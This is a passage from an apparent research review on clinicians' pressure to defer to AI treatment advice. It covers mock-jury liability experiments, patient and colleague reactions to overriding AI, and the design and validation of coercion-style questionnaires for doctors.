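Disclosure was most common, at 45%, when the tool gave only information. One obstetrician deliberately withheld the suggestion of a vaginal birth because it went against their own assessment. Most actors did not mind, but real patients may be more curious. A 71-year-old man interviewed for *Patient Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence–Supported Shared Decision-Making in UK Primary Care* asked whether the doctor might be under pressure to conform to the algorithm.

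### Choosing the worse option to avoid disagreement

The team uses "algorithmic deference" to mean choosing the option one thinks is worse in order to avoid disagreeing with an AI. The motive is usually self-protection.

In writing up the patient panel's views, the team gave an example in which option A is right 80% of the time, option B is right 20% of the time, and the AI recommends B. In 100 such cases, a doctor who always chose A would be wrong 20 times, each time having overruled the AI. A doctor who always followed the AI would be wrong 80 times, but could point to its recommendation each time.

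Whether this protects the doctor depends on how much worse it is to be wrong alone. Suppose the doctor cares only about blame. Overruling the AI leads to blame in 20 cases and following it leads to blame in 80, so following is safer only if each mistake made against the AI costs the doctor more than four times as much as a mistake made with it. In general:

break-even ratio = chance that the doctor's option is right ÷ chance that the AI's option is right

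| Chance that the doctor's option is right | Following the AI is safer for the doctor if blame for overruling is more than | Extra wrong decisions in 100 cases if the doctor follows the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 times as heavy | 60 |
| 60% | 1.5 times as heavy | 20 |
| 55% | 1.2 times as heavy | 10 |

Even a modest imbalance in blame could therefore sway a self-protective doctor when the decision is close, but it would take a very large one when the doctor is fairly sure. This fits the white paper's prediction that most disagreements will concern advice that is defensible but not the best. Deferring to such advice does less harm in each case, but it could be common, and reviewers would see nothing odd in the records. The intensive care simulation, which used extreme doses, would rarely detect this kind of deference.

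The example works only if 80% is the doctor's estimate after seeing the AI's advice. If the doctor was 80% sure of A beforehand, and the AI is right 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent of the doctor's, then a recommendation of B should cut the chance that A is right to about 31%, so choosing B would be reasonable. If the AI is right only 70% of the time, A would still be the better choice, at about 63%. Interviewers therefore need to ask what the doctor believed after seeing the advice.

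### What interviews can and cannot measure

Interviews are good for finding kinds of pressure that researchers did not think to ask about. A questionnaire about fear of lawsuits would have missed the doctor who felt exposed, or the one who felt like a "vessel" for passing the AI's facts to the patient. Researchers can later turn such remarks into questions for a larger group.

The interviews cannot show what proportion of doctors feel pressured. If exactly one of the 21 doctors had felt pressured, the 95% interval for doctors in general would run from about 0.1% to 24%, and that calculation treats volunteers as a random sample. Doctors who agree to spend two hours testing an AI may be unusually keen on it or unusually worried about it. Those who did not mention pressure may still have felt it. The white paper does not report how often the doctors followed the AI when it contradicted guidance,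 so readers cannot compare what the doctors said with what they did. The independent clinicians agreed with the outcome in 73% of their reviews, but that figure combines cases where the AI gave good advice, bad advice and no advice.

People may also be wrong about what influenced them, as the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment seemed to be. A doctor who accepted bad advice without checking it may sincerely remember being torn. A doctor who followed the AI for fear of a complaint may prefer to say that the AI's advice was good, especially if the interviewer is also a clinician. Asking doctors soon after each case, as Shared CAIRE did, reduces memory errors but not the wish to look competent.

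Lawton and colleagues think their findings agree with research elsewhere, and cite a grounded theory study in paediatric care. In grounded theory, researchers build an explanation as the interviews proceed and choose later participants to test it. For this study, researchers interviewed 16 people, mostly clinicians, in the Toronto area about a four-month-old baby on a ventilator. A simulated model gave a 60% chance that the baby could manage without the breathing tube. Nearly all participants thought the prediction broadly reasonable but decided to leave the tube in, because they could do more to prepare the baby first.

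The researchers had also deliberately included two contradictory explanations of the prediction. Many participants did not notice the contradiction. When the interviewer pointed it out, some assumed that the model must have information they lacked, while others trusted it less. The first reaction is closer to automation bias than to pressure, since these participants doubted themselves and did not describe going along with the model against their own view. The model also gave a probability rather than a treatment recommendation, so there may have been less for participants to disobey.

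The Toronto interviewers questioned people while they were still reasoning about the case, so they could see whether beliefs changed. In Shared CAIRE, doctors first had to act in front of a patient, which made the social consequences of disagreeing more real, but the researchers had to reconstruct the doctors' reasoning afterwards. A study of pressure could combine these approaches by having doctors privately record which option they believe is best just before they give the patient a recommendation, then asking in the interview about any difference between what they recorded and what they said.

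## Mock juries, patients and colleagues judging doctors who overrule AI

Doctors who fear blame can only guess whether other people would judge a mistake more harshly if the doctor had rejected an AI tool's advice than if the doctor had followed it. Researchers have therefore asked members of the public to act as jurors or patients, and clinicians to act as colleagues. Participants read cases that varied in what the AI recommended or how the doctor used it, and then judged the doctor.

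Judgements by mock jurors, patients and colleagues help in deciding what to do about the pressure clinicians feel, though they don't show how strong that pressure is. Accurate information might relieve much of it if jurors don't punish doctors for overruling AI. If they do, telling anxious doctors not to worry would be misleading, and the remedy would have to come from the law or from how hospitals record disagreements.

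### An unusual dose of chemotherapy

The first such experiment on treatment advice dates from March 2020. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), a representative sample of US adults read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an approved AI system that the hospital used routinely. The system recommended either the standard dose of a drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or five times that dose. The doctor either accepted the recommendation or rejected it and gave the other dose, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision. A higher rating means less risk of liability. The analysis covered 1,356 people, and most of those excluded had failed comprehension checks.

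Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with new participants in the United States and Germany. They included 248 physicians from four German academic hospitals because German courts give great weight to court-appointed medical experts.

| Dose given | Doctor's response to the AI | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
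|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed it | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Overruled it | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| High | Followed it | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| High | Overruled it | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the German physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

When the AI recommended the standard dose, all four groups rated a doctor who overruled it lower than one who followed it, by 1.90 points in 2020 and by 0.51 to 0.72 points in the later groups. But overruling the AI meant giving five times the usual dose, so participants may have disliked the unusual treatment rather than the decision to overrule the AI.

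Comparing doctors who gave the same dose separates the effect of disagreeing with the AI from the effect of the dose itself. In 2020, going against the AI lowered the rating by 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave, and giving the high dose lowered it by 0.68 whether or not the AI had recommended it. A doctor who rejected the AI's unusual advice and kept to the standard dose therefore gained 0.68 points for conventional treatment but lost 1.22 for disagreeing, and was rated slightly lower than one who gave the high dose on the AI's advice. In the later surveys, the ratings for accepting and rejecting unusual advice were close enough for Tacconelli and colleagues to treat them as equivalent.

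The penalty for disagreeing with AI seems to have shrunk. Among US adults who judged doctors giving the same dose, it fell from 1.22 points in 2020 to 0.42 in 2023, although Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI became more common. The overall pattern held, as Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise, but the size of the penalty also matters to a doctor deciding how much to worry. Some of the change may come from who was left in each analysis, since the researchers excluded about a third of the participants in 2020 and nearly half of the US participants in 2023. AI has also improved a great deal since 2023, and jurors may now expect more of it.

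Even the harshest ratings were not very harsh. Of the 16 averages in the table, 15 are above the scale's midpoint of 4 and the other is just below it. These experiments cannot show whether having an AI tool leaves a doctor better or worse off, because a rating is not a verdict and no group read about a doctor who worked without AI.

### A missed bleed and a missed cancer

Michael Bernstein and colleagues filled both gaps in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public considered invented lawsuits against a radiologist, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one case, the radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, the radiologist missed lung cancer, delaying treatment, and the patient died.

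The radiologist was wrong in every version, but the AI's part varied. One group read about a radiologist who had no AI. In the other four groups, the AI had either missed the abnormality too or flagged it, and the participants either learned about its error rate or did not. These are the results for the brain bleed:

| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | Just over 56% |
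| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned its error rate | About 33% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the plaintiff when the AI had flagged the cancer, again more than when the AI had missed it too (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*).

In the bleed case, the radiologist who overruled a correct flag therefore did about 17 percentage points worse with mock jurors than the one who had no AI. Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty". The evidence that an AI protects the radiologist by making the same mistake is weaker. With about 1,300 people in five groups of similar size, each group would have had at most about 260 members, so a six-point difference between two groups could easily be chance.

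Seeing the AI's error rate made participants more sympathetic to the doctor. When an AI reports nothing wrong, the relevant rate is the false omission rate, the share of its all-clear results that are mistaken. If it clears 1,000 scans and 10 of them contain a bleed, the rate is 1%. When an AI raises a flag, the equivalent is the share of its flags that are false alarms. If half of them are, good care regularly requires a radiologist to dismiss a flag. Bettelheim reports that jurors who had seen the error rate were also less likely to rule against a doctor who disagreed with the AI.

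Bernstein thinks people often imagine that AI is magic and gets everything right. The mock jurors may also have reasoned that a flag gives the radiologist a specific reason to look again, as a colleague's warning would. None of the five groups read about a human second reader, so we can't tell from the experiment whether jurors treat ignoring an AI differently from ignoring a colleague. The radiologist faces the penalty either way, but if jurors penalize ignoring a warning from any source, correcting their beliefs about AI will remove only part of the penalty.

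The invented radiologists' only mistakes were also missed abnormalities. A radiologist who doubts a flag must weigh the risk of missing something against the risk of reporting an abnormality that isn't there. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) explains that the patient in the stroke case received t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots, and it made the bleeding worse. Wrongly reporting a bleed could therefore deny a stroke patient a drug they need. In lung cancer screening, a false alarm more often means another scan. Fear of blame should push radiologists hardest to agree with the AI where a false alarm seems to do little harm, but nobody in this experiment judged a radiologist who had followed a false flag.

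For the same reason, dividing 72.9% by 50% does not give the break-even ratio for a self-protective doctor. The 72.9% applies to a radiologist who overruled a flag, and the 50% to one who had no flag to overrule. The chemotherapy experiments match a doctor's real choice better because they compare accepting and rejecting the same advice.

### Reading the scan twice

Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up that the same team published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. The researchers used the brain bleed case again, with 282 participants. In one version, the AI flagged the scan and the radiologist then read it once. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions.

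Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist who read the scan once had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% for the one who read it twice. The lower figure is close to the 56% who sided with the patient in the earlier experiment when there was no AI, though the two experiments asked different questions. Participants may have valued the independent first reading, or they may have given the radiologist credit simply for looking twice. Testing a version in which the radiologist reads the scan twice after the flag would help separate these explanations.

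This result makes pressure harder to measure. Many studies ask doctors for a decision before showing them the AI's advice. That decision resembles the first reading in this experiment, and it gives doctors something to point to if they later disagree with the AI and are wrong. They may therefore feel safer overruling the tool than they would on a ward where its result is already on the screen when they open the scan. Committing to an answer also makes doctors more resistant to advice, so there are two reasons to have some participants skip the initial decision.

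A second reading also takes time. According to Penn State, Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, thinks radiologists already have strong reasons to go along with the AI, because if they disagree with it and are wrong, a lawyer could use that against them.

### Patients who prefer the more cautious opinion

A radiologist can lose a patient's confidence even if nobody sues. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, 1,606 US adults imagined having a scan for lung cancer. The radiologist worked alone, agreed with the AI, or was either more or less concerned than the AI. The disagreement was small. One measured a nodule at 7 mm, estimated a 1% to 2% chance of cancer and recommended another scan in six months. The other measured it at 9 mm, estimated a 5% to 15% chance and recommended more imaging at once.

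Participants marked the radiologist down only for recommending less testing than the AI. Their average agreement with that radiologist's advice was 4.01 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.55 to 4.63 in the other three groups. They also rated this radiologist lower as a provider and were less likely to recommend them to family and friends. On average, participants rated a radiologist who overruled the AI to do more testing about the same as one who agreed with it.

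Much of this looks like a preference for testing rather than for obeying AI. About 40% of the participants generally wanted as much medical care as possible, and they were particularly unhappy with the radiologist who recommended less. Yet people who generally wanted little care did not side with that radiologist either. They may have thought the AI was more accurate, or the higher cancer risk may have frightened them. The participants had no information about how accurate the AI or the radiologist was, and most were probably not smokers or former smokers, the people doctors usually offer this scan to.

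If patients react this way, researchers should count overrides in each direction separately. A doctor might feel free to do more than the AI recommends but not less, and a single override rate would hide the difference.

Patients may also be wary of doctors who seem to let AI think for them. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which German adults imagined visits to an eye doctor. In the first, trust in the doctor's decisions averaged 5.00 out of 7 when the AI suggested a diagnosis and 5.37 when it only marked features on the images. In the second, this difference disappeared if the doctor had assessed the images before looking at the AI's output. Participants' willingness to follow the medical advice hardly changed. They did not know whether the AI had agreed with the doctor, so the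 experiments concern reliance on AI rather than overruling it. The participants seem to have valued an independent first look, as the mock jurors may have.

### Colleagues who think less of a doctor for using AI

Other clinicians may push doctors in the opposite direction from jurors. *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins. Each read about a physician who prescribed a new drug to a patient with diabetes. The prescription was the same in every version, but the physician either used no AI, relied on generative AI as the main decision aid, or used it only as a check.

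The clinicians rated the physician's skill at 5.93 out of 7 without AI, 4.99 when the physician used AI as a check and 3.79 when AI was the main aid. Ratings of overall competence followed the same pattern. Yet they considered generative AI moderately useful for making an assessment accurate, and a version customised for their own institution more useful.

These ratings come from one health system and one routine decision. Roughly 7% of the about 4,000 clinicians on the mailing list completed the survey, and people with strong views on AI may have been more likely to answer. None of the versions described a physician who overruled the AI, so the experiment measures a penalty for visibly relying on AI and doesn't show that colleagues would admire an override that went wrong.

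A doctor who worries about both jurors and colleagues could satisfy both by following the AI without saying so. The record would show that the doctor agreed with the AI, and the decision would look independent to colleagues. Most doctors in the Shared CAIRE consultations did not mention the AI to the patient, though possibly for reasons unrelated to colleagues. Researchers therefore cannot infer that doctors on a ward feel no pressure to follow the tool just because they don't talk about it. Logs of who opened the tool's output would be more informative.

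### What physicians expect from the law

Physicians' expectations do not match the mock verdicts very well. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, interviewed 10 US physicians, from second-year residents to experienced clinicians. (XAI is explainable AI, which gives reasons for its output.) The physicians imagined using an AI system to help choose a drug dose for a hospital patient. The interviewers asked what mistakes the computer and its users might make, and deliberately did not mention the law.

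The physicians raised legal worries anyway. All 10 feared that doctors would rely on the system without thinking, which could count as negligence. One worried about how a lawyer might use a record showing whether a physician accepted or rejected a recommendation. If the physician had rejected the AI's advice because it didn't fit the guidelines, the lawyer could ask which guidelines, and how well the physician knew them. This worry is close to the fear of overruling the tool and then having the patient die.

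But Mansi and Riedl report that most of the 10 physicians said they would disregard the AI completely if it disagreed with them, because following it might expose them to more liability. One thought rejecting three bad suggestions would be "no harm no foul". These physicians felt legal pressure to ignore the AI, while the mock jurors were generally harder on doctors who had overruled it.

Both expectations make sense. A physician who expects a court to compare the treatment with usual practice has reason to keep to familiar methods, while one who imagines a lawyer citing the AI's correct warning has reason to agree with the AI. In the experiments, jurors considered both usual practice and the AI's advice. Interviews with 10 people cannot show which expectation is more common, but they show that a question such as "Are you worried about liability when you use AI?" cannot measure pressure to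 defer, because doctors could answer yes whether they feel forced to follow the tool or to ignore it.

Mansi and Riedl also cite research showing that physicians often misjudge their legal risk, and that changes in the law have little effect on the risk they perceive. Doctors could therefore feel strong pressure where the penalty is weak, or the reverse. Researchers could measure the mismatch by giving doctors the same cases as the mock jurors and asking them to predict the verdicts. If doctors expected 90% of jurors to punish an override and the real figure was 73%, they would be overestimating the risk.

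### Extra tests instead of obedience

Instead of following or overruling the AI, doctors who fear a lawsuit can order another scan, ask a specialist or refer the patient elsewhere. Doing so mainly for legal protection is called defensive medicine, and it was common before AI. In an older US survey that Mansi and Riedl cite, 78% of physicians strongly agreed that it was becoming riskier to rely on clinical judgement instead of diagnostic tests. According to *Radiologist burnout*, fear of a lawsuit was a source of stress for more than 52% of breast imaging specialists in another survey. A study of AI therefore needs a comparison group without AI, because researchers may otherwise attribute to the tool a fear that the doctors already had.

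Bernstein and Baird both expect disagreements with AI to lead to more defensive testing, which would cost money and make patients anxious. Their mock-jury research did not test this prediction, because the story given to jurors already included the radiologist's decision.

Extra tests and second opinions are hard to classify. Suppose a radiologist believes that a nodule needs only a repeat scan in six months, but the AI recommends immediate imaging. A radiologist who orders the imaging while still believing it unnecessary has deferred against their own judgement. One who instead asks a colleague to look at the scan has followed neither plan, and may be protecting themselves or may be unsure. If a study lets doctors only agree or disagree with the AI, this second radiologist will have to pick one. Researchers should include the options doctors have in practice, and count the tests that doctors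 order while privately thinking them unnecessary.

### A proposed legal shield

On 9 November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' organisation, decided to campaign for laws that would protect doctors who choose not to use an AI tool or decline to follow its recommendation. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the policy would also make vendors, manufacturers or distributors liable when a defective clinical AI product harms a patient. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

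The policy shows that organised medicine takes the penalty seriously, but a professional body has an interest in reducing its members' liability whether or not they feel pressed to follow AI. Courts have not settled the matter either. Bettelheim reports few legal precedents on AI and malpractice in a field like radiology, and most malpractice cases end in settlements the public never sees. Mock verdicts may still influence those settlements, since each side bargains with a likely verdict in mind.

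Mock jurors also read a short account of the case instead of hearing expert witnesses argue for and against the AI's advice. They know from the start that the patient was harmed, whereas a doctor choosing a treatment doesn't know how it will turn out. If she is nearly certain that the AI's advice is dangerous, overruling it makes harm much less likely, and Tobia and colleagues point out that this could and should outweigh the legal advantage of following it. That advantage matters more when she only slightly prefers her own plan.

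Researchers could use a shield law to test how much of the pressure comes from liability. They could measure how often doctors defer to AI against their own judgement before and after a state adopts one, and compare the change with the change in neighbouring states that don't. Before any such law passes, they could run a simulation and tell a random half of the doctors that this protection applies. If those doctors deferred as often as the rest, they might not believe in the protection, might care more about patients' and colleagues' opinions, or might not have been thinking about liability in the first place.

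## Questionnaires that ask whether people felt free to disagree

Only doctors can report whether they felt unable to overrule an AI tool, since mock jurors can show only how others would judge that decision. A short questionnaire would reach many more doctors than an interview or a simulation. However, no validated scale appears to exist for measuring how obliged doctors feel to follow a clinical AI tool's advice. A scale is a set of questions whose answers add up to a score, and researchers validate it by gathering evidence that the score is consistent and measures what they intend. The closest existing scales measure whether patients felt forced into psychiatric hospital and whether employees feel expected to use a new computer system.

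### The MacArthur Perceived Coercion Scale

The psychiatric scale, called the Perceived Coercion Scale, is the better model. It is part of the MacArthur Admission Experience Survey, a 16-item questionnaire for people who have recently entered a psychiatric hospital. The scale has five true-or-false statements about the patient's freedom, choice, initiative, control and influence over the admission. Each "false" answer adds a point, so scores run from 0 to 5. Other statements in the survey cover threats, force and whether the patient had a chance to give an opinion.

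A patient's score does not always match their legal status. Aluh, Azeredo-Lopes and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the psychometric properties of the McArthur admission experience survey*, gave a Portuguese version to 208 patients. Involuntary patients averaged 3.25, but patients who had officially entered hospital voluntarily averaged 2.14. A doctor with the official right to overrule an AI might likewise feel that the right means little. The scale also seems to separate pressure from persuasion. In US hospitals, patients scored higher if others had used threats, orders or force to get them admitted, but not if others had only tried to persuade them.

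Researchers have already reworded the scale for other settings. Cusack, Steadman and Herring (2010), in *Perceived Coercion Among Jail Diversion Participants in a Multisite Study*, used it with people who had agreed to enter a treatment programme instead of staying in jail. They replaced "the hospital" with "the diversion program" and changed little else. Of the 871 people who answered all five statements, 64% marked at most one as false, and 10% marked four or five as false.

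An AI version would need more rewriting. In the table, the hospital wording largely follows *The experience of admission to psychiatric hospital among Chinese adult patients*, and the other two columns are suggestions.

| Topic | Patient entering hospital | Doctor who has seen an AI recommendation | Relative who has seen a prediction of the patient's wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | I felt free to do what I wanted about coming into the hospital | I felt free to choose a treatment the AI had not recommended | I felt free to say that the prediction was wrong |
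| Choice | I chose to come into the hospital | I chose the treatment I thought was best for the patient | I gave the answer I thought the patient would have given |
| Initiative | It was my idea to come into the hospital | (leave out) | (leave out) |
| Control | I had a lot of control over whether I went into the hospital | I had a lot of control over whether we followed the AI | I had a lot of control over whether the doctors followed the prediction |
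| Influence | I had more influence than anyone else on whether I came into the hospital | My objection would have counted if I had disagreed with the AI | The doctors would have listened if I had disagreed with the prediction |

The questionnaire has to omit the statement about initiative because it would count persuasion as pressure. A doctor might plan to give fluid, then check the chart again and become convinced that the AI was right to recommend a vasopressor. She would have to mark "It was my idea" as false. She might also say that the AI had more influence than she did, and so score 2 out of 5 without having felt any pressure. Asking what would have happened if she had disagreed avoids this problem.

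The phrase "what I wanted" is a problem for relatives, because the substituted judgment standard requires them to set their own wishes aside. A son could truthfully say that he was not free to do what he wanted, even if nobody had pressured him to accept the AI's prediction.

True-or-false answers may also be too crude for doctors, who usually face milder pressure than a threat of forced admission. The Shared CAIRE doctor who felt "slightly under pressure" to start insulin would have had to mark the statement about freedom true or false. The trial reported in *Effect of standardized post-coercion review on subjective coercion* used a German version of the survey with five-point answers, which would let a doctor report slight pressure.

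A quicker alternative is the Coercion Ladder, on which patients rate how coerced they felt from 1 to 10. Its ratings correlated moderately with scores on the five statements, at 0.56 for the French version of the scale and 0.40 for the Portuguese one. A doctor could give one such rating after every simulated case, which over 12 cases would mean 12 answers instead of 60.

### Pressure to use a tool

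Researchers who study why people adopt new technology often measure subjective norm and voluntariness. Subjective norm is a person's belief that people who matter to them think they should use a system. Voluntariness is the extent to which the person sees using it as optional. Typical questionnaire statements are "My colleagues think I should use this tool" and "My supervisor does not require me to use it".

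These statements are about using the tool rather than following its advice. A doctor whose hospital requires her to open a sepsis tool for every patient would score low on voluntariness even if she felt free to reject its recommendations. The measures would be better for studying the anonymous reviewer's concern that surrogates would feel obliged to use a patient preference predictor.

Some surveys of this kind don't ask about pressure. Choudhury (2022), in *Factors influencing clinicians' willingness to use an AI-based clinical decision support system*, surveyed 119 clinicians at a Wisconsin hospital, mostly resident doctors, who had used a calculator that recommends how much blood to transfuse. Those who expected it to be useful and easy to use saw less risk in it, and those who saw less risk were more willing to use it. On average, the clinicians disagreed that it put them (1.95 out of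 5) or their patients (1.83) at risk.

Those questions were about the risk of using the calculator, whereas a clinician under pressure worries about the risk of not following it. Earlier research found that clinicians accepted only about 49% of its recommendations. The survey cannot show whether they felt comfortable rejecting the rest, or whether they accepted some against their own judgement.

Even a direct question about colleagues can be ambiguous. Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, interviewed 20 doctors at a Singapore clinic where an AI tool sorted chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. One doctor described a "herd effect" and said she might not use the tool if many of her colleagues didn't. Another found it more credible if the rest of the team thought it was useful. The herd effect sounds like what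 Deutsch and Gerard called normative influence, while a team's good experience is evidence that the tool works. Both doctors could strongly agree with the same statement about their colleagues' views, so their answers wouldn't show which kind of influence they meant.

Participants also reacted differently to instructions from management. One doctor said that in their culture nobody asks why when "higher ups" tell them to do something. But many participants saw the institution's decision to introduce the tool as a sign that the tool was legitimate, and some assumed that someone had checked that it was safe. A voluntariness score would show that they had to use the tool, but not whether they resented this or found it reassuring.

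The Singapore doctors had little reason to feel bound by the AI's result, because a radiologist still read every X-ray. One doctor thought that relying on a tool could help a doctor's legal defence if the tool was widely used and respected, but not if it was still under trial. If other doctors agree, a questionnaire given during a pilot will miss some of the pressure that comes with wider use.

Colleagues can also press a doctor to reject the AI's advice. Huang, George and colleagues (2023), in *Are physicians ready for precision antibiotic prescribing?*, interviewed 45 physicians in India and Singapore about a possible AI tool for choosing antibiotics. A junior doctor in Singapore said that if a senior clinician did not want to follow the recommendation, the junior had to go along. This doctor would answer "no" to "Did you feel free to choose?", even though the pressure came from a person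 and was to reject the AI's advice. The question therefore needs to specify whether it is asking about freedom to reject the AI's recommendation or a senior clinician's decision.

### Building and testing a new scale

Researchers usually begin a new scale by interviewing the people who will answer it and turning their remarks into statements, but even this step can go wrong. Grosser (2026), in *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, tested an interview guide with seven German hospital doctors who had used an AI tool for choosing antibiotics. The guide was based on an existing model that divides physicians' autonomy into seven components, such as control over treatment and control over earnings.

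Half of the 22 subthemes in the doctors' answers had nothing to do with autonomy or touched on it only indirectly. Seven were about what AI can do. When discussing earnings, the doctors predicted whether AI would change their income, not whether they would have less control over it. The answers also did not cover all seven components. Grosser concludes that researchers need better ways to assess autonomy, and that the concerns extend beyond losing the authority to decide.

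Most of the seven doctors did not expect to lose clinical autonomy, but one said that a contradictory AI diagnosis would make them uncertain. Questionnaire statements about a particular disagreement may therefore reveal more than general questions about autonomy. Another doctor expected health insurers to favour listening to the AI. A scale about lawsuits and colleagues would not measure that pressure.

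After drafting the statements, researchers give them to a few hundred people and use factor analysis to find which answers tend to go together. Suppose some statements are about feeling free to disagree and others are about whether the AI is accurate. If the scale works, the answers should form two groups, or factors, one for pressure and one for trust. If they form only one, the pressure score may mostly reflect whether people like the tool.

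A loading measures how closely a statement is related to its factor. All the loadings in Choudhury's survey were above 0.70. Squaring 0.70 gives 0.49, so roughly half or more of the variation in the answers to each statement was accounted for by its factor.

The same questionnaire can produce different factors in different groups. Golay, Semlali and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived coercion in psychiatric hospital admission*, tested a French version of the MacArthur survey on 152 patients. A model with three factors (coercion, threats or force, and having a say) fitted the answers better than a model with one. Păun, Pavel and colleagues (2024), in *Perceived coercion in psychiatric inpatients*, also found three factors in a Romanian version. But when Aluh and colleagues tried three models in Portugal, the three-factor model fitted worst, and the best had one general factor and three narrower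 ones. Researchers should therefore not assume that a scale validated on doctors will work the same way for relatives.

The scale also has to be reliable. A common measure of whether its statements agree with one another is Cronbach's alpha, which in its standardised form is:

alpha = (number of statements × average correlation between them) ÷ (1 + (number of statements − 1) × average correlation between them)

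Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.70. The five coercion statements reached 0.80 in French, which corresponds to an average correlation between statements of about 0.44. In the jail diversion study, alpha was 0.69 and the average correlation about 0.31. The rewording may have made the statements less consistent, or the new group may have answered differently.

Researchers check stability by giving people the same scale twice. French patients who answered again after 2 to 14 days gave similar scores, with an intraclass correlation of 0.77, where 1 means perfect agreement. The Portuguese figure was 0.70. A doctor's sense of pressure may change from one patient to the next, so the test and retest should cover the same decision.

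A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing. Psychiatric researchers test for this by comparing involuntary patients with voluntary ones, and in the French study the two groups differed by 1.26 standard deviations. No comparable group of doctors is legally required to follow an AI, so researchers would have to create the difference. They could give all the doctors the same cases and AI advice, but tell a random half that the head of department will review every override. If the scale works, that half should score higher on pressure but rate the AI's accuracy about the same as the other half. With about 64 doctors in each half, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation.

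Varying the AI's accuracy would be a less clear test. Clinicians should trust a more accurate tool more, but if Partridge and colleagues are right that accuracy creates a duty to follow the AI, greater accuracy would also raise the pressure score.

### When answers and behaviour differ

Even a well-validated questionnaire records only what people noticed and were willing to report. Bolton and colleagues compared clinicians' questionnaire answers with their decisions in a randomised study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025. They asked 42 clinicians from 23 UK hospitals whether the patients in 12 written cases could switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics. The clinicians had the patient's data and a national decision aid for every case, and for some cases they also had recommendations from an AI and from a program based on guidelines.

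CAMO-Net, the research network behind the study, reports in *How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing* (2025) that most decisions were similar with and without the AI's recommendations, and that clinicians were able to ignore wrong advice. But they were significantly more likely to keep a patient on intravenous treatment when the AI recommended it. In the clearest case, most clinicians who saw no recommendation chose to switch the patient from intravenous treatment, while most who saw one chose not to. Across all 504 decisions, the recommendations reduced the odds of switching. Yet half of the participants disagreed that the AI had changed their decision-making.

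The half who said the AI had not changed their decisions may have been right. Suppose each clinician saw six cases with recommendations, and the recommendations changed one decision in ten at random. The chance that a clinician changed none of the six decisions would be 0.9⁶, or 53%. About half could then truthfully say that the AI had not changed their decisions, even though it had shifted the overall result. To learn whether a clinician is wrong about this, researchers need that clinician's decision on the same case before and after the advice. The AI may not have caused the whole shift, since the guideline program also advised against switching in the clearest case.

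Asking clinicians whether the AI changed their decision also doesn't show whether they were persuaded or felt pressured. In their sepsis experiment, Sivaraman and colleagues let physicians choose one or more of eight descriptions of how the AI had influenced them. Researchers studying pressure could do the same with descriptions such as "It changed my mind" and "I still disagreed but followed it".

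Researchers should also compare each person's pressure score with how often they deferred to the AI against their own judgement. A doctor who feels guilty about disagreeing but overrules the AI anyway would have a high pressure score and no deference. A doctor who follows the AI against a privately stated belief but reports no pressure may be hiding the pressure, may not have noticed it, or may have thought the two options were almost equally good. A question about expected harm would help to identify the last case.

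### Answering honestly at work

Staff may play down pressure if they think the employer who bought the tool will see their answers. In the Singapore study, a physician conducted the interviews face to face at the clinic, and everyone knew that another member of the research team had overseen the tool's introduction. That researcher stopped attending after two sessions so that participants would feel freer to criticise the tool. The team also kept junior doctors out of discussion groups with their supervisors and promised confidentiality. Kuang and colleagues acknowledge that participants may still have held back.

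Anonymity is the obvious remedy, and Choudhury collected no identifying details. But on a ward with six doctors, age and job title may be enough to identify someone. Researchers should ask for these only if they need them, and should share results with the hospital only for groups large enough to hide individuals.

If the questionnaires are completely anonymous, researchers cannot compare a doctor's answers with the same doctor's decisions. In a simulation, participants can link the two by inventing a code and entering it in both places. On a real ward, an outside research team would have to match the questionnaires to the hospital's records and keep the key from the employer, and staff would have to trust that team.

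People may hold back even on a questionnaire. Asch's students expected the experimenter to check their written answers. Researchers could estimate how much people hold back by randomly assigning half of the participants to give their names and half to answer anonymously. If the anonymous half reported much more pressure, the named answers would probably be too low. Relatives may instead fear that criticism will affect the patient's care, so someone outside the clinical team should collect their answers.

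## A live trial of an AI adviser in Kenyan clinics

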